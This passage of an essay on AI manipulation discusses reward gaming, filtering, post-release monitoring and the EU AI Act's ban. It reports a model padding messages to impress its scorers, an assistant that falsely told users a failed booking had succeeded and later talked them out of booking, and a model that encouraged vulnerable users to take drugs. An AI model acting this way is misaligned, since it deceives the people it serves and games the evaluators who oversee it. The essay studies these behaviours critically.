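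This can happen to any score that rewards revealing reasons, because a system rewarded for high scores can learn to influence the scorers. Suppose the charity's model writes a fourth message, which lists five "ethical considerations", cites a philosopher and concludes that factory farming is indefensible. The considerations are padding, but they impress the panel, which gives the message 0.95, and it would shift Ben's opinion by 7 points. Its total is 7 + 0.95*w*, which beats the argument's 4 + 0.9*w* however large *w* is. Raising *w*, which was supposed to cure indifference, only increases the padded message's lead.

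Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data. In one of their tasks, an assistant tried to book tickets and the booking system failed. Training on user ratings taught the assistant to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in some of their other tasks, but the assistant may still be rewarded for harmful behaviour that the filtering model doesn't recognise.

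Asking models to think before they answer isn't a reliable remedy either. Liang and colleagues found that it increased empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of replies containing empty rhetoric rose by 21 percentage points.

A score is harder to game if it depends on what people can do after the conversation rather than on how the message looks. The tutoring program did this by testing pupils on new shapes. The charity could ask Ben a week later to explain the argument in his own words, give the best objection to it, and say whether it also applies to fishing. A padded list would score badly on this test. The charity could also give the same marks whether he ended up for or against factory farming, so that pushing him either way would not raise the model's score.

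An essay on AI alignment, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, raises a difficulty for this proposal. It rejects the idea of an AI that gives people information without aiming at what they end up wanting. It argues that an AI has to care whether people understand in order to explain anything new and difficult, and that what people understand affects what they want. It finds no principled way to distinguish good advice from manipulation.

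The essay is right that a good explainer has to aim at some change in the listener. Ada wants Ben to understand how the pigs live, and she knows this will probably change what he wants for dinner. But we can still ask which change the system selects for. If the system gets full marks when Ben understands the case against factory farming and goes on eating pork, his diet isn't the target, even if it often changes. The line isn't sharp, because someone still has to decide what counts as understanding, and whether Ben has missed the point if he understands everything Ada says but feels nothing.

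Klenk recommends monitoring systems after their release, because manipulation may appear only once they have adapted to their users. The possibility of gaming makes this more important. It also suggests monitoring with different judges and questions from those used in training, since a system may have learned to satisfy its trainers.

### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some manipulative AI. A system falls under the ban, which has applied since February 2025, only if all of the following are true:

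1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They lead someone to take a decision that he would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to him or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first two conditions are mainly about process, and the concern with informed decisions is closer to Sunstein's view than to Klenk's. The last two are about the outcome. Combining process and outcome makes sense if manipulation isn't always wrong, since the law leaves most harmless manipulation alone. The Act also doesn't require anyone to have intended the distortion, so long as it occurs. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to systems that find a trick by trial and error, because it may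 be unclear whose purpose the trick serves.

The model that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs would be a strong candidate for the ban if a company released it. The charity's message about the neighbours almost certainly would not be, because Ben may change only his moral opinion, which isn't obviously a decision. Even if he also gives up pork, he is unlikely to be harmed by it.

The fourth condition is harder to apply to election campaigns. Voting is a decision, but voters often disagree about whether a vote for one party causes significant harm. An official applying the condition would have to take a side, even if everyone agreed about how the system had chosen its messages. It is usually much easier to agree on what counts as harm with loans, medicines and drugs.
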